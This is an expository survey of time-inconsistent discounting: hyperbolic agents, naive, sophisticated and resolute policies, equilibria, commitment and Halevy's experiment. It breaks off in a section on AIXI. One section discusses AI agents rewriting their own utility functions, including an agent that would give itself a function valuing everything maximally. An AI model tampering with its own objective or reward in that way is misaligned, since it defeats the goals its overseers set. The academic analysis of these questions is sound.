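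According to Drouhin's *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (2017), later economists often overlooked that freedom. A utility function that can vary with the date can absorb any weight tied to the date, just as date-dependent rewards could absorb a change of discount factor in the three-offer example. Strotz's theorem therefore permits many patterns of weights that are not exponential overall, and Drouhin calls its exponential formula a "mathematical artefact".

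### The general condition

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, drop the assumption that the agent counts delay from the present. They let it use a completely different set of weights at each step. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward due at step t. They prove that the agent keeps its plans in every environment if and only if, for each step k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

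dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₀(t) for every t from k onwards

The agent keeps its plans only if each later set of weights is proportional to the first over the remaining steps. According to Drouhin, Burness proved a condition of this kind for consumption plans in 1976.

One direction of the proof is easy, because multiplying all the remaining weights by the same number leaves the order of the plans unchanged.

Conversely, if the relative weight of two dates changes between step 0 and step k, we can construct a choice that the agent will reverse. The choice is between a reward of r at the earlier date and a reward of 1 at the later date, where r lies between the step 0 and step k values of the later date's weight divided by the earlier date's weight. The agent prefers one reward at step 0 and the other at step k.

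The 30 and the 80 are a choice of this kind. The 80 is better if the weight of step 6 is more than 30/80 = 0.375 times the weight of step 2. For the hyperbolic agent, this ratio is 3/7 ≈ 0.43 at step 0 and only 0.2 at step 2, so it crosses 0.375 and the agent changes its mind. Here is the same test for several agents:

| Agent | Ratio at step 0 | Ratio at step 2 | Plan at step 0 | Choice at step 2 |
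|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 80 | 80 |
| Hyperbolic, counting delay from the present | 0.43 | 0.2 | 80 | 30 |
| Hyperbolic, with weights tied to dates | 0.43 | 0.43 | 80 | 80 |
| γ drops unforeseen from 0.8 to 0.75 at step 2 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 80 | 30 |
| γ is 0.8 up to step 2 and 0.75 after it, as planned | 0.32 | 0.32 | 30 | 30 |
| Fixed deadline at step 5 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
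| Moving window of 5 steps | 0 | 1 | 30 | 80 |

An unforeseen change of discount factor always breaks the condition if at least two steps with rewards at stake remain, because it changes the ratio between those steps' weights. Even a drop from 0.8 to 0.799 would reverse some choice, though the agent might never face that choice.

A discount factor that varies by date doesn't make an agent abandon its plans if the agent applies the whole schedule from the start. The agent with the planned drop to 0.75 allows for it at step 0, so it never intends to wait for the 80. By step 2 it has the same discount factor as the agent with the unforeseen drop, and both take the 30. The second agent changes its plan to do so, because it had intended to wait for the 80.

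The hyperbolic agent with weights tied to dates gives step t the weight 1/(1 + t), whichever step is the present. At step 2, rescaling the present's weight to 1 gives step 6 a weight of 3/7. The 80 is then worth about 34.3, and the agent keeps waiting. Sozou's agent, which is unsure of its hazard rate, has exactly these weights as long as it survives. Drouhin gives a continuous version, in which an agent at date t gives a later date s the weight t/s. Its discount rate falls with distance, as in other hyperbolic discounting, but it never changes its plans. Rasmusen (2008) likewise argues in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* that whether an agent keeps its plans depends on whether it measures time from the present, not on the shape of its discount function.

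### Deadlines and moving windows

An agent with a fixed deadline, or fixed lifetime, keeps to its plans because it meets the general condition. Its weights are 1 up to the deadline and 0 afterwards, whatever the present step, so each set of weights is proportional to the first, with αₖ = 1. With a deadline at step 5, the three-offer agent plans to take the 30 and does so. By then its planning horizon has shrunk from five steps to three, but this doesn't change how it ranks the remaining plans.

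A moving window, or constant horizon, breaks the condition. With a window of five steps, the agent cannot see the 80 at step 6 from step 0, so it plans to take the 30 at step 2. At step 1 the window reaches step 6, so the agent changes its plan, passes up the 30 and collects the 80. This outcome is worth nothing by the agent's step-0 weights, although a patient observer would call the change an improvement.

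As the offers get closer, the hyperbolic agent becomes less willing to wait for the larger one, while the agent with the window becomes more willing. An agent can therefore be time-inconsistent without being impulsive.

A moving window can also make an agent wait forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent's window covers only the present step and the next. At the first step it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the second step it prefers 3/4 at the next step to 2/3 now, so it waits again. It always plans to stop at the next step but never does, so it earns nothing.

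A longer window wouldn't help, because the largest reward in view would always be at the far end of the window. An agent that discounts exponentially does stop waiting. With γ = 0.8 it waits one step and takes a reward of 2/3, and with γ = 0.95 it waits three steps and takes 4/5. An agent with a fixed deadline also stops waiting when it reaches the deadline.

Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs use a moving window, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. They say serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games offer rewards that keep improving in this way.

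### The cost of a small inconsistency

Computers round numbers, so the weights a program uses may never be exactly proportional from one step to the next. Lattimore and Hutter show that small deviations can cause only a little regret. Regret is the return the agent expected from its first plan minus the return of what it actually does, both calculated with its step-0 weights. For the hyperbolic agent in the three-offer example, the regret is 11.43 − 10 = 1.43.

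Let Dₖ be the total difference between the weights at step k and those at step k + 1, added up over all steps from k + 1 onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

Regret ≤ D₀ + D₁ + D₂ + … + ε

The sum stops at the first step from which no policy could gain more than ε, measured with the step-0 weights. We can make ε as small as we like, but a smaller ε may require more terms.

To prove this, Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss one step at a time. Switching from the step-0 weights to the step-1 weights changes the loss by at most D₀. The agent's new plan is at least as good as its old one under the step-1 weights, so measuring the loss against the new plan can't make it smaller. They repeat the argument with D₁, D₂ and so on, until the agent can lose at most ε more.

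For the agent whose discount factor drops unexpectedly from 0.8 to 0.75 at step 2, we can rescale the new weights to match the old ones at that step without changing the agent's choices. The differences between the old and new weights over steps 3 to 6 then add up to about 0.2. Since the largest reward is 80 instead of 1, the regret is at most about 80 × 0.2 = 16. The actual regret is 1.77. Like the earlier bounds on the loss from a changed discount factor, this bound is loose but shrinks to zero as the change does.

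Lattimore and Hutter also apply the bound to an agent that discounts exponentially but can only compute a limited number of steps ahead. Its regret is at most the total discount weight beyond its first look-ahead. With γ = 0.8 and rewards no larger than 1, the largest possible return is 5, and the bound is about 1.6 for an agent that considers five steps at a time and 0.06 for one that considers 20.

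For some environments, the bound is nearly exact. In one example, the agent gives full weight to every later step up to a deadline but none to the present step. It can stop at any step and then receive a reward of almost 1 at each step until the deadline, and these rewards are slightly higher if it stops later. Since the present step doesn't count, the agent seems to lose nothing by waiting. It keeps waiting until no rewards are left, and so misses almost all the reward it had planned to collect.

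### Two ways of staying the same over time

"Staying the same over time" can mean that an agent applies the same rule at every step or that it keeps the same ranking of its options. The hyperbolic agent applies the same rule but changes its ranking of the 30 and the 80, while the agent with a deadline keeps its ranking even though its weights, counted from the present, are different at every step. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) defines both properties for choices between dated payments, along with a third that researchers often confuse with them.

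Time invariance means that the agent ranks payments the same way at every date if we count their delays from that date. Time consistency means that it ranks two payments with fixed calendar dates the same way whenever we ask. Stationarity means that, if we ask on a single date, postponing both payments equally doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose an agent has time invariance and stationarity, and at step 0 prefers 80 in six steps to 30 in two steps. By time invariance, it will have the same preference at step 2, when the payments would fall at steps 8 and 4. By stationarity, it will still have that preference if both payments are moved two steps earlier, to steps 6 and 2. These are the original dates, so the agent is time-consistent. The other two cases work similarly.

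It follows that an agent can have all three properties, just one of them or none, but never exactly two:

| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with a constant factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, counting delay from the present | No | Yes | No |
| Moving window | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic, with weights tied to dates | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed deadline | No | No | Yes |
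| Exponential, with an unforeseen change of factor | Yes | No | No |

Evidence about people often concerns only stationarity. Many people, for example, would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. Giving both answers on the same day doesn't show that anyone abandons a plan. Someone whose weights are tied to dates could give the same answers and then, three years later, wait the three weeks for the $50 as planned. Drouhin concludes that only experiments that question the same people on different dates can demonstrate time inconsistency.

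In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Schwarz doubts that a failure of time invariance always means that the person has changed. Suppose you like wine now and then, but not two days running. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you want some today. You will also have wine in nine days, so you would rather not have any in ten. When the tenth day comes, you still don't want any, so your choice about drinking wine that same day differs from the one you made ten days earlier. This breaks time invariance, but your tastes are the same and you have kept to your plan. Schwarz argues that Halevy's definitions leave out what happens before and after each date.

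We can meet this objection in a decision process by including yesterday's wine in the state, so that the reward for drinking depends on it. The weights can then stay the same. But the objection still applies to an observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know about yesterday's wine.

### Halevy's experiment

Halevy tested all three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between a sooner payment of $100 and a payment a week later, which ranged from $99 to $110 in steps of $1. The smallest later payment that a student preferred to the $100 served as a measure of impatience. Halevy took this measurement three times:

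1. At the start, for a choice between today and one week later.
2. At the start, for a choice between week 4 and week 5.
3. In week 4, for a choice between that day and one week later.

A student's choices are stationary if the first two answers agree, time-invariant if the first and third agree, and time-consistent if the last two agree. The students also answered the same questions for payments of about $10, with similar results.

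In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the earlier or the later choice about weeks 4 and 5 would count. Students might therefore have given the same answer twice to reduce their risk. To rule this out, Halevy ran a second experiment in which the gap was five weeks, only the later choice counted, and the students didn't know in advance what the second part would involve. These are the results for the $100 payments:

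| Properties of the student's choices | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Only time-invariant | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Only stationary | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Only time-consistent | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

In the main experiment, 56 students were time-consistent and 61 were not. Hyperbolic discounting from a moving present, the usual explanation of inconsistency, requires choices that are time-invariant but not stationary. Only 12 of the 61 fit that pattern, and only 3 of those 12 were more impatient about immediate payments than distant ones. The reverse pattern, stationary but not time-invariant, was twice as common and resembles the choices of an exponential agent whose discount factor has changed.

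A survey on a single day would have led to wrong predictions about many of these students. Of the 66 who made stationary choices, 25 later changed their minds, and another 15 students made non-stationary choices but kept to them.

Exact agreement is a strict test, since a student whose answers differ by just $1 fails it. When Halevy allowed a $1 difference, the share with all three properties rose from 35 to 48 per cent, and the share with none fell from 21 to 10 per cent. The number of students who were only stationary barely changed, from 25 to 24, so careless answers don't seem to explain this group.

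However, these students' answers may have changed without any change in their time preference. Someone who is short of cash in week 4 has a good reason to want money at once. Of the 25 students who always chose the immediate payment on at least one of the two occasions when they could have it that day, only 4 were time-invariant. But lack of cash can't be the whole explanation, because 15 of the remaining 53 students with stationary choices were also inconsistent.

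Halevy suggests that doubts about payment could explain why some students were only time-consistent. A student might distrust the experimenter at first, but expect that if the money is still on offer in four weeks, waiting one more week will be safe. If nothing happens to change that expectation, the student will wait as planned.

### One objective or a succession of them?

The hyperbolic agent that counts delay from the present always follows the same instruction to maximise reward weighted by its distance from now. In this sense, it has one objective throughout. But "now" refers to a different date at each step, so the agent prefers different outcomes at different steps. At step 0 it prefers that the process end with the 80, and at step 2 it prefers the 30.

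Strotz wrote that a man who drops yesterday's plan does so because today he is "a different person with a new discount function", which is the old one moved forward in time. He compared the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next one takes over, with his own favourites. There is no clear answer to what the family as a whole wants, and Strotz thought the same was true of a person whose plans keep changing.

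Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, make a similar point about governments. Unless the discount rate is constant, successive governments will disagree about the best policy even if they have the same utility function for consumption and the same discount function, because each discounts from a different date.

Whether these agents change their objectives depends on which of the three meanings of "objective" is used. If an objective is a reward function, none of them changes its objective. If it is a reward function together with a discount function that counts delay from the present, the hyperbolic agent and the agent with the moving window keep the same objective, while the agent with a deadline changes its objective at every step. If it is a ranking of the remaining policies, the hyperbolic and moving-window agents change their objectives, while the agent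 with a deadline keeps the same one. The exponential agent with an unforeseen change of discount factor is the only one in the table that changes its objective under both of the last two meanings.

The ranking matters more to someone who has to rely on an agent's plans. If a person was counting on the 80, it helps them little that the hyperbolic agent's code hasn't changed. The ranking also determines whether the agent has any reason to interfere with its own later choices. At step 0, the hyperbolic agent would be better off by its own standards if someone withdrew the 30, though what it does about this depends on whether it foresees its change of mind. The agent with a deadline would gain nothing from such a restriction.

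Gul and Pesendorfer interpret Strotz's model in terms of one person's preferences over decision problems, meaning the sets of options the person may face later, rather than a series of selves. In the three-offer example, the hyperbolic agent at step 0 values having only the 80 ahead at 11.43 and having only the 30 ahead at 10. If it foresees that it will choose the 30, it also values having both at 10. A single ranking of option sets can express both what the agent wants now and what it expects to do later. This makes the agent's position at step 0 coherent, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because at step 2 the agent would object to losing the 30.

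Pitis's argument that discounting is part of an agent's preferences assumed a form of time consistency, so it doesn't cover agents that reapply hyperbolic weights or a moving window at each step. To extend the argument to these agents, we would have to treat each step's preferences separately, which is close to Strotz's view.

An observer who measures an agent's patience at intervals can mistake a consistent agent for an inconsistent one, or the reverse. At step 0, the hyperbolic agent with weights tied to dates values a reward one step away at 1/2 of an immediate one. At step 10, it values such a reward at 11/12 of an immediate one. It seems to have become much more patient, though its ranking of dated outcomes has never changed. The ordinary hyperbolic agent always gives the next step a weight of 1/2, so it seems stable, though it keeps abandoning its plans.

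An agent that combines several objectives may have to choose between keeping its plans and applying the same rule at every step (time-invariance). Pitis's work-and-play agent was time-invariant when it added up its two valuations afresh at each step, but it kept postponing work. When it carried its adjusted weights forward instead, it kept its plan but no longer applied the same rule at every step.

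*Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* similarly argues that a group not ruled by a single member can be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance. When the members discount exponentially, each has both properties, so their own choices can't show which one the group should keep.

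## Predict what a time-inconsistent agent will do

We can predict a time-consistent agent's actions from its reward function and discount function, apart from ties. For a time-inconsistent agent, we also need to know how it deals with its changing preferences. At step 0, the hyperbolic agent with weights 1/(1 + t) prefers the reward of 80, but at step 2 it prefers the reward of 30. Which one it gets depends on whether it overlooks this conflict, plans around it or holds to its first plan.

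### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Skalse and Abate define a type of policy for each of these responses:

- A **resolute** policy maximises the return as weighted from the start, and keeps doing so at every later step.
- A **naive** policy finds the best plan by the present step's weights and takes the first action of that plan, ignoring the possibility that it will later abandon the rest.
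- A **sophisticated** policy takes the action that is best by the present step's weights, given what the same policy will actually do afterwards.

In the three-offer example, the hyperbolic agent that planned to wait for the 80 but took the 30 was naive. The sophisticated agent works out at step 0 that it would take the 30 if it waited. Waiting is therefore worth only 10 to it, so it takes the 11 at once. The resolute agent waits, passes up the 30 and collects the 80.

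These outcomes are worth 10, 11 and 11.43 by the weights of step 0. Foresight helps the sophisticated agent by that standard, but that agent gets the least undiscounted reward, with 11 points against 30 for the naive agent.

Naivety can also leave an agent with a loss. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can pay 1 for a gym membership, then exercise for a reward of −16, then receive a reward of 30. With the same hyperbolic weights, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, but once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. The resolute agent joins and exercises, and the sophisticated agent never joins. The naive agent joins but doesn't exercise, so it loses the membership fee and gets no benefit.

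The pattern depends on the discounting. These are the rewards that different agents collect in the three-offer example:

| Discounting | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Hyperbolic, counting delay from the present | 30 | 11 | 80 |
| Moving window of 5 steps | 80 | 11 | 30 |
| γ = 0.8 at steps 0 and 1, γ = 0.75 from step 2 | 30 | 30 | 80 |

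The sophisticated agent with the moving window takes the 11 because it knows that at step 2 it will wait for the 80, which lies outside its window at step 0. In the last row, the agent applies a single discount factor to the whole future at each step. Its sophisticated version foresees that the factor will drop to 0.75 but still waits, because the 30 is worth 19.2 to it at step 0.

Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are all optimal. The best plan from the start is still the best at each later step, so the naive and resolute agents agree. The sophisticated agent agrees with them because a policy is optimal if no change to a single action can improve it. Lattimore and Hutter show more generally that the three policies have the same value under any time-consistent discounting, including with a fixed deadline.

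The three policies also require different knowledge. A sophisticated agent has to know how its weights will change, so it can't plan around an unforeseen drop in its discount factor. A resolute agent has to keep track of the current step. Suppose a resolute agent with hyperbolic discounting can take 2 now or 3 one step later. At step 0 it takes the 2, because the 3 is worth only 1.5. If it faces the same choice at step 2, it waits for the 3, because under its original weights the 2 is worth 2/3 and the 3 is worth 3/4.

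Skalse and Abate leave open which of these policies best describes people. Which policy a trained agent follows can depend on the training method. In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) observe that researchers have mostly designed reinforcement-learning algorithms for non-exponential discounting to learn the resolute policy. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress towards learning sophisticated policies in continuous time as "very limited".

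### Later selves as players in a game

Strotz saw two sensible options for a person who expects to change plans. The person can restrict their own later choices, or use what Strotz called "consistent planning" and choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

He also proposed a formula for the consistent plan, in which the person should act like an exponential discounter whose weights initially fall at the same rate as the person's own. For the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), the matching discount factor is 1/e, about 0.37 per step. An exponential agent with this factor takes the 11 in the three-offer example, as the sophisticated agent does. If the first offer were 8, the sophisticated agent would wait for the 30, which it values at 10. The exponential agent would take the 8, because it values the 30 at only 4.1.

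Strotz derived his formula for a person who consumes continuously. He fixed the amount each self consumes during its brief turn and let the self choose only how to spread that amount. He acknowledged in a footnote that letting each self choose the amount gives a more complex theory, which he had not finished.

Robert Pollak addressed the problem in "Consistent Planning" (1968), and later economists treated it explicitly as a game. Lattimore and Hutter's version has one player for each step, who chooses only that step's action and judges the outcome by that step's weights. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player gains by deviating from it in any situation, given what the later players will do, and this is also the definition of a sophisticated policy.

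If the process has a last step, we can find an equilibrium by backward induction, working from the last decision to the first. In the three-offer example, the sophisticated hyperbolic agent first works out that it would take the 30 at step 2, then compares the 11 with waiting for that 30, and takes the 11.

Backward induction starts from the last decision, so it cannot be applied directly to a process that never ends. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the number of actions and observations is finite and the expected value of the distant future shrinks to zero. They cut the process off after some number of steps, find an equilibrium of the shortened game by backward induction, and repeat this with later and later cut-offs. Some of the resulting policies agree with one another over longer and longer stretches, and so approach a limit. No player can gain by deviating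 from this limit, because the rewards after the cut-off become negligible as the cut-off moves later.

### Equilibria that need memory or chance

An equilibrium may require the agent to remember what it has done. Skalse and Abate give an example in which a hyperbolic agent stands at a junction. It can enter a long corridor, which pays 100 after 29 steps, or take a detour, which pays 1 at once and leads back to the junction two steps later. (Each detour has a 1 per cent chance of ending the process instead.) The agent's options are worth the following:

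| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Enter the corridor now | 3.33 |
| Take the detour once, then enter the corridor | about 4.1 |
| Take the detour every time | about 3.0 |

The agent would gain by taking one detour first if it always entered the corridor, and by entering the corridor if it always took the detour. Neither fixed choice is therefore an equilibrium, and Skalse and Abate conclude that every sophisticated policy here must involve chance.

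That conclusion holds for policies that depend only on the state, but not always for policies that can depend on the past. Suppose the agent takes the detour 33 times in a row and enters the corridor on every 34th visit. On the first visit, following this rule is worth about 3.338, slightly more than the 3.333 for entering the corridor at once. On the 34th visit, another detour would be followed by a new round of 33 before the next scheduled entry, and would be worth only about 3.326. The agent therefore never gains by deviating, and it never has to randomise. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which allows policies to depend on the whole history.

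Researchers often want policies without such a memory, so they allow randomisation instead. Cao and Wang first add a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, measured by entropy, and prove that the modified problem has an equilibrium. They then shrink the bonus to zero to show that the original problem has one too. Their proof covers problems with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, provided the rewards and transitions satisfy certain growth conditions.

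A natural way to find the equilibrium is to start with any policy, work out the best response to it at each step, and repeat. Cao and Wang prove that, with the entropy bonus, a version of this method converges quickly if the agent discounts strongly enough. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting in which the method can alternate forever between two policies and never reach the only equilibrium.

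### When there is more than one equilibrium

Knowing that an agent is sophisticated may still not be enough to predict what it will do. Recall Lattimore and Hutter's agent that can stop at any step for a reward of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and whose window covers only the present step and the next. The naive version waits for ever. The sophisticated version has exactly two equilibria:

- **Stop at odd-numbered steps.** The agent stops at the first step and gets 1/2.
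- **Stop at even-numbered steps.** The agent waits once and gets 2/3 at the second step.

In both, a player who is due to stop has no reason to wait, because the next player would wait too, and the reward would then fall outside the first player's window. A player who is due to wait gets a larger reward at the next step by waiting.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could choose between the equilibria, since it moves first, and would choose the second for the larger reward. But the player at the second step could use the same argument. It would prefer to switch to the first equilibrium, wait, and get 3/4 at the third step. If every player can reselect the equilibrium, the agent never stops, like the naive agent. The equilibria therefore predict behaviour only if something fixes which one the players follow. Lattimore and Hutter call this problem "surprisingly understudied"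 and count it as a reason to use time-consistent discounting.

Ties can also produce several equilibria. Suppose the last offer in the three-offer example is 150 instead of 80. At step 2, the hyperbolic agent is indifferent between 30 now and 150/5 = 30. At step 0, however, it values the 30 at 10 and the 150 at about 21.4. In one equilibrium it expects to take the 30 at step 2, so it takes the 11 at once, and in the other it expects to hold out for the 150, so it waits.

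Skalse and Abate settle such ties by having the agent choose with equal probability among equally good actions. They prove that this rule gives exactly one policy in any process with a limit on its length. Under this rule, the agent would value waiting at about 15.7 and turn down the 11, but an actual agent might break ties differently.

### A discount factor that depends on the date

An agent's discount factor can also change over time. Gan and colleagues study agents that apply a single factor to the whole future at each step, but know that the factor will be different later. They compare such an agent to a young person who expects to care more about the future in middle age but can't feel that way yet.

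In the worked example, the discount factor is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 at every step after that. An agent with a constant factor of 0.1 would stay in the starting state forever, and one with a constant factor of 0.8 would leave it for a second state. The first player would like to stay, but it knows that the next player will leave by an action that gives no reward at that step. It therefore moves to a third state, which gives a reward of 4 immediately and 3 at every later step. Neither constant factor would lead to this choice, so averaging the two agents' behaviour, or assuming one of them prevails, would give the wrong prediction.

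Gan and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists, and their proof shows how to find one. They assume that the discount factor approaches a limit over time, and that the limit isn't one of the switching points where the best policy changes. Because there are only finitely many switching points, the factor eventually stays between the same two. From then on, all the players agree on the best policy. Backward induction from that date gives the earlier players' actions.

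If the limit is itself a switching point, the discount factor may keep crossing it, and the players may never settle on one policy. Gan and colleagues therefore let each player tolerate a small loss. An approximate equilibrium then exists even in this case, because policies that are optimal on either side of a switching point have nearly equal values close to it.

Computing an exact equilibrium can be very slow. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given first action belongs to some equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, even if the discount factor is constant up to some date and zero afterwards. This means that no algorithm can always decide it in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

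The result depends on writing the date in binary. A date of one million takes only 20 binary digits, but backward induction has to work through all one million steps. If the description had to be as long as the number of steps, the hardness would disappear. The proof starts from an ordinary agent with a constant discount factor and a distant deadline, whose first action is already EXPTIME-hard to find. So a distant change in the rule is enough to make prediction hard, whether or not the agent is time-inconsistent. An agent with a constant factor and no deadline is much easier to predict, because algorithms can find its best policy in polynomial time.

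### What an agent would pay to bind itself

At step 0, the sophisticated hyperbolic agent would give up as much as 0.43 of reward to have someone withdraw the 30. It could then count on waiting for the 80, which is worth 11.43, instead of settling for the 11. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it already expects to wait for the 80. The agent whose factor drops from 0.8 to 0.75 at step 2 would give up at most 1.77 to prevent the drop, which is the loss from that change calculated earlier.

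Instead of removing the option, the agent could arrange a penalty for taking the 30. At step 2, the hyperbolic agent values the 30 at 14 more than the 80, so any penalty above 14 would make it wait, and it would never incur the penalty. By the same calculation, it would give up as much as 14 in reward at step 2 to escape a binding it had wanted at step 0.

Commitment doesn't always make an agent more patient. At step 0, the sophisticated agent with the moving window would give up as much as 19 in reward to commit to taking the 30 at step 2, since it would otherwise settle for the 11. This commitment would prevent it from holding out for the 80.

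Strotz thought that people often buy commitment. His examples were savings plans with poor returns and his own decision to receive his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. In his view, commitment isn't more common because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to pay to keep their options open. In the three-offer example, if there were even a 4 per cent chance that the 80 would never appear, waiting for it would be worth about 10.97 at step 0. The hyperbolic agent would then prefer the 11 and have no use for the binding, even if it were free.

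### Changing one's own discounting

An agent that can rewrite its own program has another way to bind itself. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) argues that such an agent would in some sense regard its future selves as other agents, and could improve their behaviour by changing its utility function. It would make its future selves apply the weights it wants now.

For the hyperbolic agent at step 0, this means tying its discount weights to dates. It would then wait for the reward of 80 and have no reason to change its discounting again.

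If the agent could not rewrite its program until step 1, when it already prefers the 30 to the 80, it would fix weights that favour the 30. Two agents with the same rewards and discount function could therefore end up with different lasting objectives just because one could modify itself earlier.

The 2019 paper also claims that an agent whose utility function emerges unpredictably will "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This is a weak argument for any particular agent, because training doesn't pick a discount function at random from all possible ones.

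An agent that discounts exponentially has no such reason to change. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent with a constant discount factor will not choose to modify its utility function or discounting if it judges modifications by its present standards and makes only those that are strict improvements. The proof relies on the constant factor, so it doesn't cover hyperbolic agents.

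What an agent will do also depends on how it evaluates its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) considers an agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. This agent would give itself a function that assigns the highest value to everything. If it could change only its weights in the three-offer example, it would stop discounting, because the 80 would then count in full. The paper also considers an agent that ignores how a modification would affect its later actions, and so may or may not modify itself. Similarly, a naive hyperbolic agent sees nothing to gain from rewriting its discounting, because it expects to follow its plan anyway.

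### Which self should decide?

Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, asks how to make an inconsistent agent consistent on its behalf. His agent has a long-term reward and a short-term reward, such as the pleasure of food, and discounts the short-term one faster. At each step it recomputes the total of the two discounted sums, as Pitis's work-and-play agent does. It makes long-term plans but abandons them when a short-term reward is near.

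Armstrong considers three remedies, and finds a drawback in each of the first two:

- **Freeze the present weights.** The agent becomes resolute, but the short-term reward soon stops mattering. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, its weight relative to the long-term reward falls to about 5 per cent after five steps.
- **Use the same factor for both.** If both factors are 0.9, the agent is consistent, but a steady short-term pleasure counts for five times as much in its plans as it did at 0.5.
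- **Preserve the way of life.** The designer looks at how the agent typically lives and chooses a new reward that leads to roughly the same mix of long-term achievement and indulgence.

In a comment, Vanessa Kosoy replies that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent designing its successor would want the successor to follow the agent's present utility function. This predicts well what the agent would choose now if it could. Anyone who offers it as advice to someone else is assuming that the present self has more authority than the later ones, which is the point in dispute. Strotz saw no general answer, but in practice he trusted people to plan how to divide their spending over the rest of their lives, as long as the plan started a couple of years later.

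The way we describe an agent's options can also affect whether it seems to interfere with its later selves. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* considers an agent that wants to prevent itself from going south later. We can say that the agent removes "go south" from its set of actions. Or we can leave the set unchanged and say that the agent moves to a new state, where "go south" has the same effect as some other action. The two descriptions are almost equivalent, but the agent restricts its own actions only in the first. In the second, it just prefers one state to another, and the formal test counts it as time-consistent.

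Similarly, if the hyperbolic agent pays to have the 30 withdrawn, we could say that it pays to enter a state where reaching for the 30 achieves nothing. The payment then looks like an ordinary purchase, but the agent at step 2 still wishes that the agent at step 0 hadn't made it. To find the conflict under either description, we need to compare how the agent ranks the same outcomes at different steps.

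### Is an equilibrium policy the agent's objective?

A resolute agent's objective is clearly to maximise the return as weighted from the start. A sophisticated agent will reliably follow its equilibrium policy without revising it later, and none of its selves can gain by deviating alone, but this may not make the policy its objective.

But an equilibrium can be worse for every self than another available plan. At step 0 of the three-offer example, the hyperbolic agent would rather wait for the 80, but it takes the 11 because it can't trust itself at step 2. That ends the process, so the selves at steps 1 and 2 get nothing, though they would also have gained from the plan to wait. Lattimore and Hutter themselves say that it isn't always clear that players should follow a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

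The sophisticated agent's equilibrium choices also don't follow a consistent ranking of outcomes. Suppose a coin toss at the start decides whether the 30 will be available. The agent takes the 11 if the 30 will be available and waits for the 80 if it won't, so its choice between the 11 and the 80 depends on an offer it never takes. An agent that maximises a return with one fixed set of weights would choose the 11 in both cases or the 80 in both, unless the two were exactly tied. Lattimore and Hutter use an example of this kind to prove that an equilibrium policy may not be optimal under any single set of weights.

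We could still use a reward function that rewards the agent for following its equilibrium policy, but not to predict what the agent would do if the offers changed. We could work out its new equilibrium, at least where there is only one, from the original rewards and weights and the fact that the agent is sophisticated.

In some cases, however, an equilibrium looks exactly like the pursuit of a fixed objective. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* discusses a case from Pollak's work in which satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption. Suppose a hyperbolic agent has a stock of 110 to consume over three steps. At step 0, its best plan is to consume 60, 30 and 20. At step 1, it changes the plan for the remaining 50 to 33.3 and 16.7. A sophisticated agent would foresee this change but still consume 60 at step 0, so naive and sophisticated agents behave identically.

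An agent with fixed weights of 1, 5/9 and 5/18 on the three dates would also consume 60, 33.3 and 16.7, and would have planned to do so from the start. It would match the hyperbolic agent's consumption for any initial stock. But only the sophisticated hyperbolic agent would give up some of its stock at step 0 to guarantee the division into 60, 30 and 20, so the fixed weights describe that agent's consumption but not all of its preferences.

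## Build learning agents that do not discount exponentially

The agents in the three-offer example know in advance what they can get and when. A learning agent must learn this, so its designer has to choose how the agent weights delayed rewards without knowing how long the delays will be. Researchers have studied this choice in universal agents, which are mathematical ideals, and in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates future rewards.

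### Why AIXI needs a horizon

AIXI is a universal agent, meant to act well in every environment that a computer program could simulate. As Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), it combines a general method of prediction with ordinary planning. At each step, it does the following:

1. Consider every program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions.
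2. Discard the programs that contradict what has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
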